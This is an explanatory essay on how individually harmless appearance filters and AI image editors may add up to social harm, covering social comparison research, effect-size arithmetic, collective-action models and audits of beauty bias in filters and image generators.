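# Aggregate harms from individually harmless AI features: the case of appearance filters

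## Appearance filters, social comparison and harm without misuse

An appearance filter is software that alters a person's face or body in a photo or live video to make it look better by some standard. Suppose a fifteen-year-old uses one to smooth her skin and narrow her nose a little in a selfie, then shares it with two hundred friends. She chose the change herself and broke no law or platform rule, and nobody could point to a friend who is worse off for having seen the picture. But if most of those friends do the same, each of them spends the day looking at faces that look slightly better than the real ones, and may start to judge her own face against them. This would be an aggregate harm, meaning harm that results from many people's choices together, though no single choice does noticeable harm or breaks a rule. Researchers disagree about whether appearance filters cause such harm.

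People prettified their own pictures long before smartphones. MIT Technology Review's *Beauty filters are changing the way young girls see themselves* traces the habit to purikura, photo booths in Japanese arcades of the mid-1990s where customers could decorate their portraits. Snapchat brought live face effects to a mass audience in 2015, and nearly every large visual platform soon followed, according to *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*. Applying a filter now takes a swipe, and sometimes no action at all. One respondent to ParentsTogether's *Social Media Beauty Filters Survey Results* (2021) described opening the camera and finding skin smoothing already switched on.

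### How the tools alter a face

A live filter alters the video from a phone's camera one frame at a time. A neural network finds the face and places dozens of points along the jaw, around the eyes and lips, and down the bridge of the nose. The software joins the points into a mesh of small triangles that moves with the head. To narrow the nose, it shifts the points on either side of the bridge towards the middle and squeezes the pixels inside each triangle to fit its new shape. It smooths skin by averaging neighbouring pixels while leaving sharp edges, such as eyelashes, alone. It can also add make-up. The phone repeats this many times a second, so the altered face keeps up as the person blinks and talks.

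Filters can smooth the skin without changing the shape of the face, or they can reshape the face, which filter makers call "deformation" or "face distortion". MIT Technology Review interviewed two teenage sisters who preferred reshaping. When asked to define "Instagram face", the elder listed a small nose, big eyes, clear skin and big lips. A person wrote the rule behind each smoothing or reshaping effect, and the filter applies that rule to every user.

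A generative editor is an AI model that redraws a photo from an instruction, such as "put me on a beach", and has no such rule. In one common design, the diffusion model, the editor compresses the photo into an array of numbers and turns the instruction into another. It then starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, each guided towards a picture that fits both the instruction and the original photo, and finally expands the result into pixels. The model was trained on a very large collection of images to produce realistic pictures. Every pixel it returns is new, including those of the face, unless the product masks off the face and pastes the original back in.

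A generative editor asked to change the background can therefore also slim the subject's nose. This is unrequested beautification, a change towards a beauty ideal that the user did not ask for. The maker of a live filter can say in advance what it will do to a nose, because someone set the value, but the developer of a generative editor has to test it on many faces to find out how often it makes such changes.

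### How many people use them

The best recent surveys measure the use of AI image tools in general, not face editing specifically. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 41% of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, surveyed in March 2026, had used an AI image or video generator or editor. The share was 46% among 16- and 17-year-olds. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that about four in ten of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, surveyed in autumn 2025, had used chatbots to create or edit images or videos. Both figures cover images of any kind, so they are better read as upper limits on the share who had retouched a face with these tools. They probably also miss much live filtering, which children may not think of as AI.

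Surveys about filters themselves are older or narrower. Girlguiding's *Girls' Attitudes Survey 2024* covered a representative sample of over 2,500 UK girls and young women aged 7 to 21. Of those aged 11 to 21, 54% wished they looked the way they do with filters on social media, which implies that at least half had tried one, and 36% felt pressure to use them. PetaPixel's *One Third of 18 to 25-Year-Olds Edit Their Photos for Social Media* (2024) reports a poll of 778 people, commissioned by an identity-security firm, in which 33% admitted to editing photos of themselves before posting. The most common edit was adjusting light and tone. Among about 1,130 women in *Social media use and negative body image perception in Saudi Arabian women*, 42% applied filters every time or almost every time, and 15% never did. These results do not contradict each other, because the surveys asked different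 people about different behaviors, but no single figure can summarize them.

The companies have better data. In 2021 Facebook said that over 600 million people had used at least one of its augmented-reality effects on Facebook or Instagram, and Snapchat said that 200 million people a day played with or viewed its effects. Neither would tell MIT Technology Review how much of that use involved beautification rather than other effects, such as puppy ears. That breakdown matters more for aggregate harm than the totals do, because what a teenager sees depends on the share of her own friends who use beautification filters.

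Among teenage filter users surveyed by the campaign group ParentsTogether, 63% used filters to "look more beautiful" and 58% to hide a feature they disliked. In focus groups with preteens run by Claire Pescott, a researcher at the University of South Wales, boys talked about funny ears, while girls of 10 and 11 talked about flawless skin.

### Why another person's edited face might matter

The usual explanation starts with the psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed in 1954 that people have a drive to evaluate themselves and, where there is no objective standard, do so by comparing themselves with others. He wrote about opinions and abilities; later researchers extended the idea to looks, which also lack an objective standard. Upward comparison means judging oneself against someone who seems better off, in this case better looking. It does not always hurt, since a person may see a better-looking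 friend as proof of what a new haircut can do. The worry about filters is that viewers come away feeling plainer.

Festinger also argued that people compare themselves mainly with others who are similar to them. A classmate is a closer match than a film star, and a lightly smoothed classmate is a closer match than one with elf ears. Mia Lerner, a 17-year-old body image activist, described this experience in NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (2026). She can easily dismiss an obviously AI-generated picture, but she slides into comparing herself with people who are "just slightly edited." Pescott doubts that even obvious edits are so harmless, because she thinks viewers still aspire to a look they know is unreal. For the same reason, she expects labels on filtered photos to help little. Lerner's account suggests that the edits nobody notices should have the strongest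 effects, while Pescott's view implies that telling people about an edit will not protect them. One girl's testimony and one researcher's impression cannot settle the question, but experiments can test both claims.

How much a comparison hurts should also depend on internalisation, the degree to which the viewer has adopted a social ideal, such as thinness or poreless skin, as her own goal. Two girls can agree that a picture is beautiful, but the comparison can hurt only the one who feels she ought to look like that.

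A filter can cause trouble without any comparison to friends, because it shows the user an improved version of herself. Self-discrepancy theory, which the psychologist E. Tory Higgins set out in 1987, holds that a gap between the actual self (who I think I am) and the ideal self (who I would like to be) produces disappointment and dissatisfaction. Before filters, the ideal self was mostly a vague wish. Now users can see it on their own moving faces. Lerner used AI to "fix" her nose and liked the result, but her real nose had not changed. For *Mirror, Mirror, Am I Beautiful?*, Zhang, Hao and Li (2026) interviewed 45 Chinese filter users aged 18 to 44. Some had settled into moderate retouching and a fairly natural look, while others avoided their unedited pictures altogether. Causation may also run the other way, with a strong ideal leading people to use filters. *When the AI Self Becomes the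 Ideal Self*, a systematic review, includes surveys of 780 users by Garg and colleagues, in which a closer fit between filtered face and ideal self went with heavier use.

Most studies measure body dissatisfaction, a negative judgement of one's own appearance. A researcher in Adelaide University's *Swipe right?* describes it as arising from the gap between how people see their current body and how they wish they looked. It can be a passing state or a lasting trait. To measure the state, an experimenter asks people to mark on a line from 0 to 100 how satisfied they are with their looks right now, shows them pictures, and asks again. To measure the trait, a questionnaire asks how they feel about their looks in general, and the answers tend to be stable over months. Much of the argument over filters is about this difference. A ten-minute dip in satisfaction is a real result, but it becomes a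 public-health concern only if repeated dips lower satisfaction lastingly or if the dips come many times a day.

Filters may also change what people take for granted. In *Cinch, filter, erase*, Coffey, Dobson and colleagues (2025) studied young people who edit their selfies with phone tools, filters and apps such as Facetune. Participants assumed that everyone's photos were edited and felt they had to keep up, according to the lead researcher's summary in HomeWord's *‘Perfect Bodies and Perfect Lives’*. Young women said that the "baseline standard to just feel normal" was higher than ever. Interviews like these cannot show that the baseline rose or that filters raised it, but they do show that some users experience editing as a response to other people's editing, a link that an aggregate harm would require.

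### How to read the effect sizes

Studies measure dissatisfaction on different scales, so researchers convert their results into common units. The one that experiments use most is *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. Say one group of women looks at edited selfies and another at landscapes, and both then rate their satisfaction with their looks from 0 to 100. The selfie group averages 54, the landscape group 60, and the standard deviation is 20:

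$$d = \frac{60 - 54}{20} = 0.3$$

With an effect of that size, the two groups overlap heavily. If you picked one woman at random from each, the one who saw selfies would be the less satisfied about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Hedges' *g* corrects *d*, which tends to be slightly too large in small samples. A *d* of 0.30 becomes a *g* of 0.29 with ten women in each group, but *g* still rounds to 0.30 with two hundred in each.

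Surveys usually report a correlation, *r*, which measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from -1 to 1. If *r* between hours of filter use and body dissatisfaction is 0.2, the best-fitting straight line predicts that a girl whose use is one standard deviation above average will be 0.2 standard deviations above average in dissatisfaction. The correlation could arise because filters make girls unhappy, because unhappy girls use filters more, or because something else causes both.

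A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a weighted average, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are usually the larger ones. If a study with 50 people per group finds a *d* of 0.5 and another with 200 per group finds 0.1, their plain average is 0.3, but their weighted average is 0.18. If journals publish positive results more often than null ones, which is known as publication bias, the pooled average will be too high however many studies it covers.

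Small effects can still matter when very many people are exposed. Suppose dissatisfaction scores follow a bell curve and a clinic treats anyone more than two standard deviations above the current average. A lasting increase of 0.1 standard deviations in everyone's score would raise the share of people above that threshold from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 6,000 more people per million. This estimate depends on the increase being lasting, and an experiment that ends after ten minutes provides no evidence of that.

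### Why tests for misuse come back clean

Developers of generative AI have built much of their safety testing around misuse. They list what a system must not produce, such as sexual images of real people or forged documents. Testers then try to elicit these outputs and count how often the system complies. In response, the developer adds refusals, automatic checks on outputs and bans for offending accounts. This approach is right for some harms involving images of people. Common Sense Media (2026) reported in July that almost a quarter of teens had seen AI-made explicit material showing themselves or someone they know. Each of those images is a forbidden output with a maker and a victim, and a system that refuses the request prevents that harm.

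Any reviewer following the same procedure would pass the fifteen-year-old's selfie. She is editing her own picture, her request is polite, and the output is a pleasant portrait. Ten million requests like hers would yield a violation rate of zero. That rate would be accurate, and more thorough testing would not change it, because the procedure scores one request and one output at a time and neither contains anything wrong. Facebook's review of new face effects, as MIT Technology Review described it, looked for problems such as hate speech and nudity, which a filter that narrows noses does not contain. Facebook did ban effects that openly promoted cosmetic surgery, and Meta's 2026 settlement with most US states goes further for minors. But the settlement also sorts filters one by one and leaves subtle smoothing available, the kind that Lerner finds hardest to resist comparing herself with.

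If a filtered picture does harm, it mostly harms people who didn't use the filter that day, such as friends who see the picture or a girl who posts an unedited one next to it. The harm also depends on how many other people are using filters, which can't be determined from a single request. Refusing one user would do very little, because her friends' feeds would look much the same and she would look plain by comparison. Refusing everyone would take away something people value. Caroline Rocha, a make-up artist, told MIT Technology Review that filters were a lifeline after a bereavement and a stroke, though she later turned against the beautifying kind.

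To foresee a harm that no single use causes on its own, a developer would have to know how much people's view of their own faces shifts when the faces around them are edited, and whether that shift grows in proportion to the share of people editing or faster.

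## How individually harmless choices can add up to harm

Filters could cause harm in four ways, and how fast the loss grows depends on which are involved. Each use could harm the user slightly. The pictures could make other people who see them feel plainer. People who care how they look compared with their friends could have to use filters just to keep up. And a single model serving millions of people could make their faces look more alike. Several of these could happen at once, but each requires its own conditions, and an experiment that would detect one can miss another completely.

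### Small effects on the user

The simplest case involves only one person. Suppose that each use of a filter lowers a girl's satisfaction with her real face by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for her to notice. If none of the loss wears off, fifty uses lower her satisfaction by 0.1 standard deviations, the same shift as in the earlier clinic example. But if each loss fades overnight, her satisfaction is unchanged after a year of daily use.

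This kind of harm also requires that users not connect the loss with the filter, since most people give up a product they know makes them feel worse. Smoking once met both conditions. In an interview for the University of Birmingham, Heather Widdows, a philosopher who studies beauty norms, cites smoking as the classic case of a debate that moved from individual choice to public health, partly to protect smokers from their own habit.

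A developer can look for harm to a filter's users by giving the filter to a random half of a group of volunteers and comparing the two halves some months later. A girl who worries about the effect can also protect herself by not using the filter.

### Side effects on people who see the pictures

Someone who doesn't use filters is still exposed to other people's filtered pictures. Economists call the effect of one person's choice on somebody else an externality. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Thomas Schelling (1973) used the word "internality" for the effect of a choice on the person who makes it. A filtered selfie has a positive internality, since the user likes the result, and it may have a negative externality, but only if friends see the picture, compare themselves with it, and are hurt more than encouraged overall.

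Small losses spread over many people are easy to underrate. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows this. In his example, a community has just over a million people. For each person in turn, we can either give that person half a million extra minutes of life, about a year, or give one extra minute to each of the million others. Giving the year looks right every time. But if we always do so, everyone gains one year, whereas if we always gave the minutes, everyone would gain two.

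The same arithmetic could apply to selfies. Say a filtered selfie gives the poster 100 units of pleasure and takes one unit from each of her 200 friends. She notices her gain, but none of her friends notices losing a single unit. Once all 201 of them have posted, each has gained 100 units and lost 200.

### An illustrative example, and a trial that misses the loss

The numbers in this example are invented. Filtering gives the user a benefit *b* of 1. Everyone, filtered or not, loses *c* times *s*, where *c* is 3 and *s* is the saturation, meaning the share of people in the group who use the feature:

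$$U_{\text{filter}} = b - cs = 1 - 3s \qquad\qquad U_{\text{no filter}} = -cs = -3s$$

| Share who filter | Someone who filters | Someone who does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 (the first to start) | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.97 | -0.03 | -0.02 |
| 50% | -0.5 | -1.5 | -1 |
| 100% | -2 | -3 (the last holdout) | -2 |

Whoever filters is ahead by 1 in every row, so filtering is the better choice whatever other people do. But if everyone filters, everyone ends up at -2 instead of the 0 they would have if nobody did. Although each user bears part of the loss her own filter causes, in a community of a thousand people that part is only 0.003.

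Schelling called this kind of situation a multiperson prisoner's dilemma. He described how hard it is to escape with a number *k*, the size of the smallest group that would gain by abstaining together while everyone else did not. In this model *k* is a fraction *b*/*c* of the population, which here is a third. If a third of people abstain, *s* falls to two-thirds and the abstainers are at -2, the same as under universal filtering. With a few more members they come out ahead. But the people who still filter are at -1, so every abstainer is tempted to leave. Schelling's model also assumes that everyone has the same effect on others, which isn't true when one person's selfie is seen by two million followers.

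Suppose the developer runs an ordinary trial, giving the filter to a random 1% of users and comparing them with the rest. The filtered users average 0.97 and the others -0.03, so the filter appears to make people better off by 1. The developer then launches it to everyone, and average welfare falls to -2. The trial measured *b* correctly but did not measure *c*, because the loss was the same in both groups and canceled out when the developer compared their averages. A larger trial would not help, since the difference would still be 1 even if half of all users had the filter. Statisticians call this problem interference. One person's treatment affects another person's outcome, so the untreated group no longer shows how people would fare if no one had the filter.

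To estimate *c*, the developer has to compare whole groups that have little contact with each other and differ in the share of people who use the filter. If 10% of people filter in one town and 90% in another, average welfare is -0.2 in the first and -1.8 in the second, so the loss shows up in the comparison.

The conclusion changes if *c* is below 1. If *c* is 0.5, for example, universal use leaves everyone at 0.5, which is better than 0, and no boycott could make its members better off. The trial on 1% of users would still find a difference of 1, but this time the decision to launch would be right on average. When *c* is below 1, the only people who lose are those who do not filter, whether by choice or because the software handles their faces badly. If *c* is 0.5 and 80% of people filter, they are at 0.6 and the other 20% are at -0.4.

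The example also assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the share of users. Suppose it grows faster, as 3*s*² instead of 3*s*. If everyone filters, each person still loses 3. But when 10% filter, each person loses only 0.03, and the average net gain is 0.07. A developer that experimented on whole towns but gave the filter to no more than 10% of residents would see a benefit, launch the filter, and again bring everyone down to -2.

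### When people value looks by comparison

In the example, the benefit of filtering stays at 1 however many people do it. In a positional race it rises, because an unfiltered picture looks worse as more of the pictures around it are filtered. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, the economist Robert Frank (2005) asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people, he reports, choose the smaller house. But most also prefer four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. He therefore calls housing a positional good, one whose value depends heavily on comparison, and holiday time a nonpositional one. Because of this difference, people give up leisure to buy bigger houses, but everyone's relative position stays the same.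 Frank argues that there would be no race if people cared just as much about having more leisure than their neighbours.

Looks may be positional too. Frank (2004) writes in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* that in a job interview "looking good is an irreducibly relative concept", because it means looking better than the other candidates. When some candidates buy custom-made suits, the others make a weaker impression unless they spend more too, and once they all have, each candidate's chances are the same as before. Frank also retells the story of a 13-year-old in Illinois who was nicknamed Rabbit for her slight overbite and begged her parents to send her to an orthodontist. In Adam Smith's day, he points out, an overbite did not mark social position, because even rich children could not have their teeth straightened.

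Some survey evidence supports this general pattern. Harvard Magazine's *Mansion on the Wrong Side of Town* describes how Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, for *Is more always better?* (1998), gave hypothetical choices like Frank's to 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. For income, 48% preferred having half as much money if it was more than other people had. For holidays, 85% simply wanted the most weeks. The survey also asked about attractiveness, and Solnick remarked that if looks are positional, people who have cosmetic surgery raise the standard for everyone else. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) repeated the method in France, with mostly consistent results. Still, hypothetical answers from one school of public health are weak evidence about how teenagers feel about their faces.

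Schelling's title comes from a case in which people voted differently from how they behaved. After a Boston hockey player suffered a brain injury in 1969, another player told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, that he went without one because the other players did, and that nobody would mind if the league required them. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) on Schelling's later book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* adds that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. Economists have since asked students a similar question about social media, namely how much they would pay for everyone to quit together.

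A filter user can be in the hockey player's position. Suppose that a girl finds filtering a chore and counts it as a loss of 0.5, while posting an unfiltered picture loses her *s* in standing among her friends, where *s* is the share of them who filter. When 20% of them filter, she leaves her pictures alone. When 80% do, she filters, though she would rather that nobody did. In the developer's usage figures, she then looks like someone who wants the feature. She also has to guess *s*, because she often cannot tell which pictures her friends have edited. The young people Coffey and colleagues interviewed assumed that everyone's pictures were edited, and a girl who assumes this will filter no matter how many of her friends actually do.

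But competition over pictures alone cannot produce the large loss in the worked example. If all that matters is how a girl's picture compares with the average, and everyone's picture improves by 1, then *c* equals *b* and everyone is back at 0, minus the trouble of editing. For universal filtering to leave people well below 0, something has to stay the same while the pictures improve. The obvious candidate is the girl's real face, which she still sees in the mirror and her classmates still see at school.

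### One model for millions of faces

Homogenisation is the narrowing of the range of faces that results when many people use the same system. Edited faces could stay as varied as real ones if every circle of friends admired a different look, but some filters are used very widely. *Filters of Identity* (Doh, Canali and Oliver, 2025) counts 62.2 million posts made with a single TikTok filter called "Prettiest". Another filter, Bold Glamour, makes skin lighter, lips fuller, noses smaller and eyes larger, and the researchers consider these changes hard to detect.

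A filter that moves faces towards a shared template can make someone who never uses it look unusual. In a made-up example, real noses are 36 millimetres wide on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A girl whose nose measures 38 is two-thirds of a standard deviation above average, which nobody would remark on. If a popular filter moves every other nose halfway towards a template of 32 millimetres, the filtered noses average 34, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Her real nose is 2.7 standard deviations above that average, wider than nearly all the others.

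Part of that comes from the shift in the average and part from the narrowing. If people had instead picked among many filters whose templates also averaged 32 millimetres but varied as much as real noses do, the standard deviation would be 2.1 millimetres, and her nose would be 1.9 standard deviations above average. The rest comes from people sharing one template. This matters to her only if people judge what is normal by the filtered pictures.

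Computer scientists study a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms that rank job candidates. Each firm does better if it replaces its own judgement with a more accurate shared algorithm. But when all of them do this, they can hire worse people overall, because they all underrate the same candidates, some of whom separate judgements would have caught. The filter users in the worked example face the same problem.

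Later work gives less cause for alarm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the popular objection that a shared algorithm leaves more people with nothing because it shuts the same people out everywhere. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job under any system, and a shared algorithm changes only who those ten are. They take more seriously the objection that one algorithm wastes information that several would pool, though they note that a firm could in principle combine several into one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in one hiring model and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk.

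These reassuring results only partly apply to faces. Hedden and Raghavan's point about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs. They grant that if every firm hired everyone above a set score, a person would be more likely to find work when firms used different algorithms, but they set that case aside because it assumes extra jobs. That case fits appearance, because any number of faces can count as normal. A shared template could therefore reduce the number of people who are seen as normal. They also say that a bias is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many, and this advantage of monoculture does apply to faces. If TikTok changed the template in Bold Glamour, the change would affect every picture people made with the filter from then on.

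### Who does the harm?

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called harm of this kind accumulative. His definition, as Kernohan gives it in *Rights against Polluters*, is close to that of aggregate harm but requires only that no single person's action be enough to cause the harm. No single car emits enough exhaust to hurt anybody, but a city full of cars can make the air unhealthy. The definition leaves open whether each driver causes a tiny harm or none.

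Parfit argued in a 1984 book that a person can act wrongly by belonging to a group that together does harm, even if his own act makes no difference. He withdrew this view in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft (Parfit, 1988), where he held that the effects of single acts are enough to explain the wrong if people count them properly. In his best-known case, each of many torturers used to raise one victim's pain in imperceptible steps until it was severe. Now each torturer presses a button that raises every victim's pain by one step. After all of them have done so, every victim suffers as much as before. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts just as wrongly as he used to, because he adds the same total amount of pain, and that this seems less bad only because nobody feels much sympathy for a victim whose pain has risen imperceptibly.

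Parfit's remedy was to imagine the same harm concentrated on one person. In the worked example, with a thousand people, one more user takes 0.003 from each of them, or 3 in all. Concentrating that harm gives a filter that benefits its user by 1 and takes 3 from one of her friends. Few people would use it, and if he is right, they have just as much reason to avoid the real one. If *c* were 0.5, the friend would lose half of what the user gains, and many people would find that easier to accept.

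Parfit believed that pain could get worse imperceptibly, though he knew this was disputed. If a loss too small to feel were no loss at all, it would be hard to explain how the victims end up in agony, since no step would have made any of them worse off. A more serious objection is that later acts may really have no effect. In Parfit's example, people pour pints of water into a cart for thirsty men in a desert, and once the cart is full, another pint just makes it overflow. Similarly, if viewers' dissatisfaction stops rising once most of the pictures they see are edited, a girl who starts filtering at that stage does no harm, though earlier users did. Whether her selfie does harm therefore depends on how dissatisfaction changes with the share of edited pictures, which the developer also needs to measure.

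### Does a selfie wrong anyone?

An obvious objection is that nobody wrongs anyone by posting a selfie. A girl who smooths her skin with a filter takes nothing that belongs to her friends. They have no right to see only unedited faces, and they can scroll past hers. If she wrongs them, so does everyone who wears make-up, gets braces or is naturally pretty.

This seems correct as a claim about wronging people, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should act. Kernohan argued that theories of rights cannot justify protecting people from harms that are both public and accumulative, and concluded that pollution rules should aim to prevent harm to people's interests instead. Starting a car violates nobody's rights, but governments still regulate exhausts. The bareheaded hockey players did not wrong each other either, and they still voted for helmets.

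Frank wants to slow positional races but is cautious about when to intervene. He imagines some people who would together pay $1,000 to wear purple shirts and others who would pay $2,000 not to see them. He does not think this justifies a ban, because the freedom to choose one's clothes matters more than any one shirt, and because the people who dislike purple may get used to it. Where the harm from falling behind is purely psychological, he allows that it may be best to let people deal with it themselves. He thinks the case for acting is much stronger when the harm is tangible, as when parents who cannot match their neighbours' spending on houses have to send their children to worse schools. By that test, the reply succeeds if people get used to edited faces and are only mildly annoyed in the meantime, but fails if the hurt lasts or if people who post their real faces lose dates, jobs or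 respect.

Widdows thinks that they do lose respect. According to the University of Birmingham's *Everyday Lookism and the Demands of Beauty* (2019), a briefing on her work, beauty has become an ethical ideal by which people judge themselves and others as good or bad. To say that a woman has "let herself go" is to criticise her character. Widdows argues that nobody forces women to take part, but staying out is not a real option, and once the modified body counts as normal, people have to work on theirs just to be normal. She grants that beauty practices also bring pleasure and that people enjoy sharing them. A reviewer of her book *Perfect Me* accepts that people talk about beauty in moral terms but complains that the book leaves unclear whether people must be as beautiful as they can or only meet some minimum. The reviewer finds a minimum more plausible. For filters, a minimum would also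 be more troubling, because raising it affects people who never wanted to compete. The girls who told Girlguiding that they felt pressure to use filters may have had this in mind, or something much milder.

The comparison with make-up and braces still partly holds, because they too can raise the standard of appearance for other people. But they require money, time or discomfort, which limits how many people use them and how far they go. A smoothing filter requires none of these, and some cameras apply one by default.

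The reply also defends only the girl, not the developer. Frank takes from the economist Ronald Coase the principle that when people cannot bargain with each other, the burden of adjusting should fall on whoever can bear it most easily. Two hundred friends cannot negotiate over every selfie, and a viewer often cannot tell which pictures to discount. A developer can turn off a default filter for everyone in one update and leave it in the menu for people who welcome it, as Caroline Rocha once did. The developer also cannot claim that its contribution is too small to matter, because one decision can change *s* for millions of people at once.

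## Audits of what filters and image generators do to faces

A popular filter can make real noses look wide by comparison only if it narrows noses, and researchers can check whether it does without asking anyone how they feel. In an audit, they run a large set of faces or requests through a system and measure the output. Auditing a filter is fairly simple because researchers can compare each result with the original face. AI systems that draw a person from scratch have no original, so researchers need another standard, and their choice greatly affects the findings.

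### Appearance filters

In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied one popular filter to photographs of 462 people and asked 2,748 participants to rate the attractiveness of the faces from 1 to 7. Each participant rated ten faces, all of different people, and was not told that half of the pictures were filtered. The filter raised attractiveness ratings by a median of one point. It lowered no face's rating and left only 18 unchanged.

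Women's ratings rose slightly more than men's (1.53 points against 1.34), and ratings of people aged 39 to 55 rose more than those of people aged 19 to 31 (1.57 against 1.18). Ratings did not differ significantly by ethnicity, before or after filtering. The lower a face was rated before filtering, the more its rating rose. This is partly because a face already at 6 can rise by only one point, and a face that scored low by chance will tend to score higher the second time. But one would also expect this pattern from software that moves every face towards the same template.

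The filtered faces also seemed more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy than the same faces unfiltered. Someone who posts an unfiltered face among filtered ones might therefore seem roughly a point less attractive, and somewhat worse in character. Within the filtered set, though, attractiveness explained about 90% less of the variation in perceived intelligence than among the originals. Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could therefore weaken people's bias towards the good-looking. That would hold only where everyone uses filters, and anyone who didn't would still be at a disadvantage.

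Riccio, Oliver and colleagues tested for homogenisation directly in *OpenFilter* (2022). They applied eight Instagram filters to FairFace, a collection of photographs chosen for its diversity of race, age and gender. They then used six face-recognition models, which turn each face into a list of numbers so that two pictures of one person get similar lists. With each model, they measured the distance between the lists for 500 pairs of faces, which shows how alike the faces are, at least to the software. According to a follow-up paper, *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* (2022), filtered faces were closer together than unfiltered ones, but the best recognition models could still tell people apart as well as before. This partial convergence is enough to support the nose example, in which the filter only halved the spread.

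Swinburne University of Technology's *New research finds Instagram promotes white appearances, cultural appropriation and plastic surgery* describes researcher Lauren A. Miller's analysis of 225 beautifying Instagram filters. The filters typically smoothed the skin, and almost always plumped the lips and shrank the nose. Lighter eyes were common, and a "fox eye" shape had replaced the "doe-eyed" look of early filters. Miller calls the result ambiguously "exotic" but close to whiteness. The announcement gives no percentages. It also counts every filter equally, though people use some far more than others, so it describes which filters were available better than what people saw. Meta decided to remove most filters from its platforms by late 2025, and Miller expects people to keep editing in other apps, where the changes are harder to identify.

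### Faces from prompts that never mention beauty

Text-to-image generators make pictures from written descriptions, without a starting photograph. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 of them, released between 2022 and 2026, including systems from OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI. They asked each system for images of a person of a given ethnicity or nationality, sex and occupation, facing the camera. The prompts covered 14 ethnic or national groups, two sexes and eight occupations, with five images of each combination, for a total of 1,120 images per system. Further prompts left out one of the three terms, which brought the total to 51,300 faces. None of the prompts mentioned looks.

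The comparison set was 89,435 photographs of real people from six research collections. Three computer models scored every face. Two were neural networks trained to predict how people rate photographs. One was trained on SCUT, a collection of Asian and White faces rated by people in China, and the other on MEBeauty, a multi-ethnic collection. The third model, SwinFace, was trained to predict which celebrity photographs were labeled "attractive", and served as a check on the other two.

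Across the 27 systems, generated faces scored an average of 1.23 standard deviations above the photographs on SCUT, 0.94 on MEBeauty and 0.43 on SwinFace. At a gap of 1.23, a random generated face would outscore a random photograph roughly four times in five.

The size of the gap depends on which photographs are used, and about four-fifths of the photographs come from FairFace. The SCUT gap is 1.98 against the standardised portraits of the Chicago Face Database, but 0.06, indistinguishable from zero, against the photographs in the MEBeauty collection. On SwinFace, generated faces score below the photographs in three of the six collections. It is therefore too simple to say that generated faces are "more attractive than real people". For the worry about filters, the natural baseline would be the pictures a teenager's friends were posting before these tools arrived, which none of the collections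 was built to represent.

For comparison, Alvero and colleagues also scored 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models, which averaged 0.85 standard deviations higher than the generated faces on SCUT and 0.60 higher on MEBeauty. Even so, 23% of the faces generated from ordinary prompts, such as a request for a nurse or a cook, scored above the median fashion model, and 37% did when the prompt asked for a woman. The comparison relies entirely on the automated scores, which had a problem.

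### When the score and the raters disagree

Judging by the automated scores, developers seem to be fixing beauty bias already. The gap shrinks with each new Midjourney and OpenAI version, and three recent systems from Google and xAI show no gap or a negative one.

To check this, 550 US adults rated 1,374 of the faces, 760 generated and 614 photographed, on a scale from 1 to 7. They saw oval crops without hair, clothes or background, and each picture got about 20 ratings. Photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with at least ten rated images scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. The gap appeared in each of six broad racial and ethnic categories and for both sexes.

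| System | Automated gap (standard deviations, mean of three scores) | Human gap (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | -0.01 | 0.62 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | -0.52 | 0.37 |
| Grok Image (xAI) | -0.22 | 0.59 |
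| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.02 | 0.34 |

For Midjourney, the gap in automated scores and the gap in human ratings move in opposite directions. For OpenAI, both gaps shrink, but the human one shrinks so little that the change could be chance. Stable Diffusion 3 has a large gap in the automated scores but the smallest of any model in the human ratings.

Image by image, the automated scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.48 for SCUT, 0.51 for SwinFace and 0.61 for MEBeauty, so each accounts for between 23% and 37% of the variation in human ratings. That would be enough to sort a large set of pictures into more and less attractive halves, but it is much less useful for comparing systems. Across the 23 generators, the figures that Alvero and colleagues published give a correlation of only about 0.3 between the automated gap and the human one, and that comes entirely from the three Google and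 xAI systems at the bottom. Among the other 20, the automated gap is not useful for predicting the human one.

On photographs from its own collection that it had not seen in training, the SCUT model's predictions had correlated with people's ratings at 0.92. The correlation fell to 0.48 when both the pictures and the raters changed. Alvero and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.50 in advance for this measure, their primary one, and reported that the model missed it. They used the automated scores to compare patterns across systems and groups, and relied on the human ratings for any claim about how attractive people find the faces.

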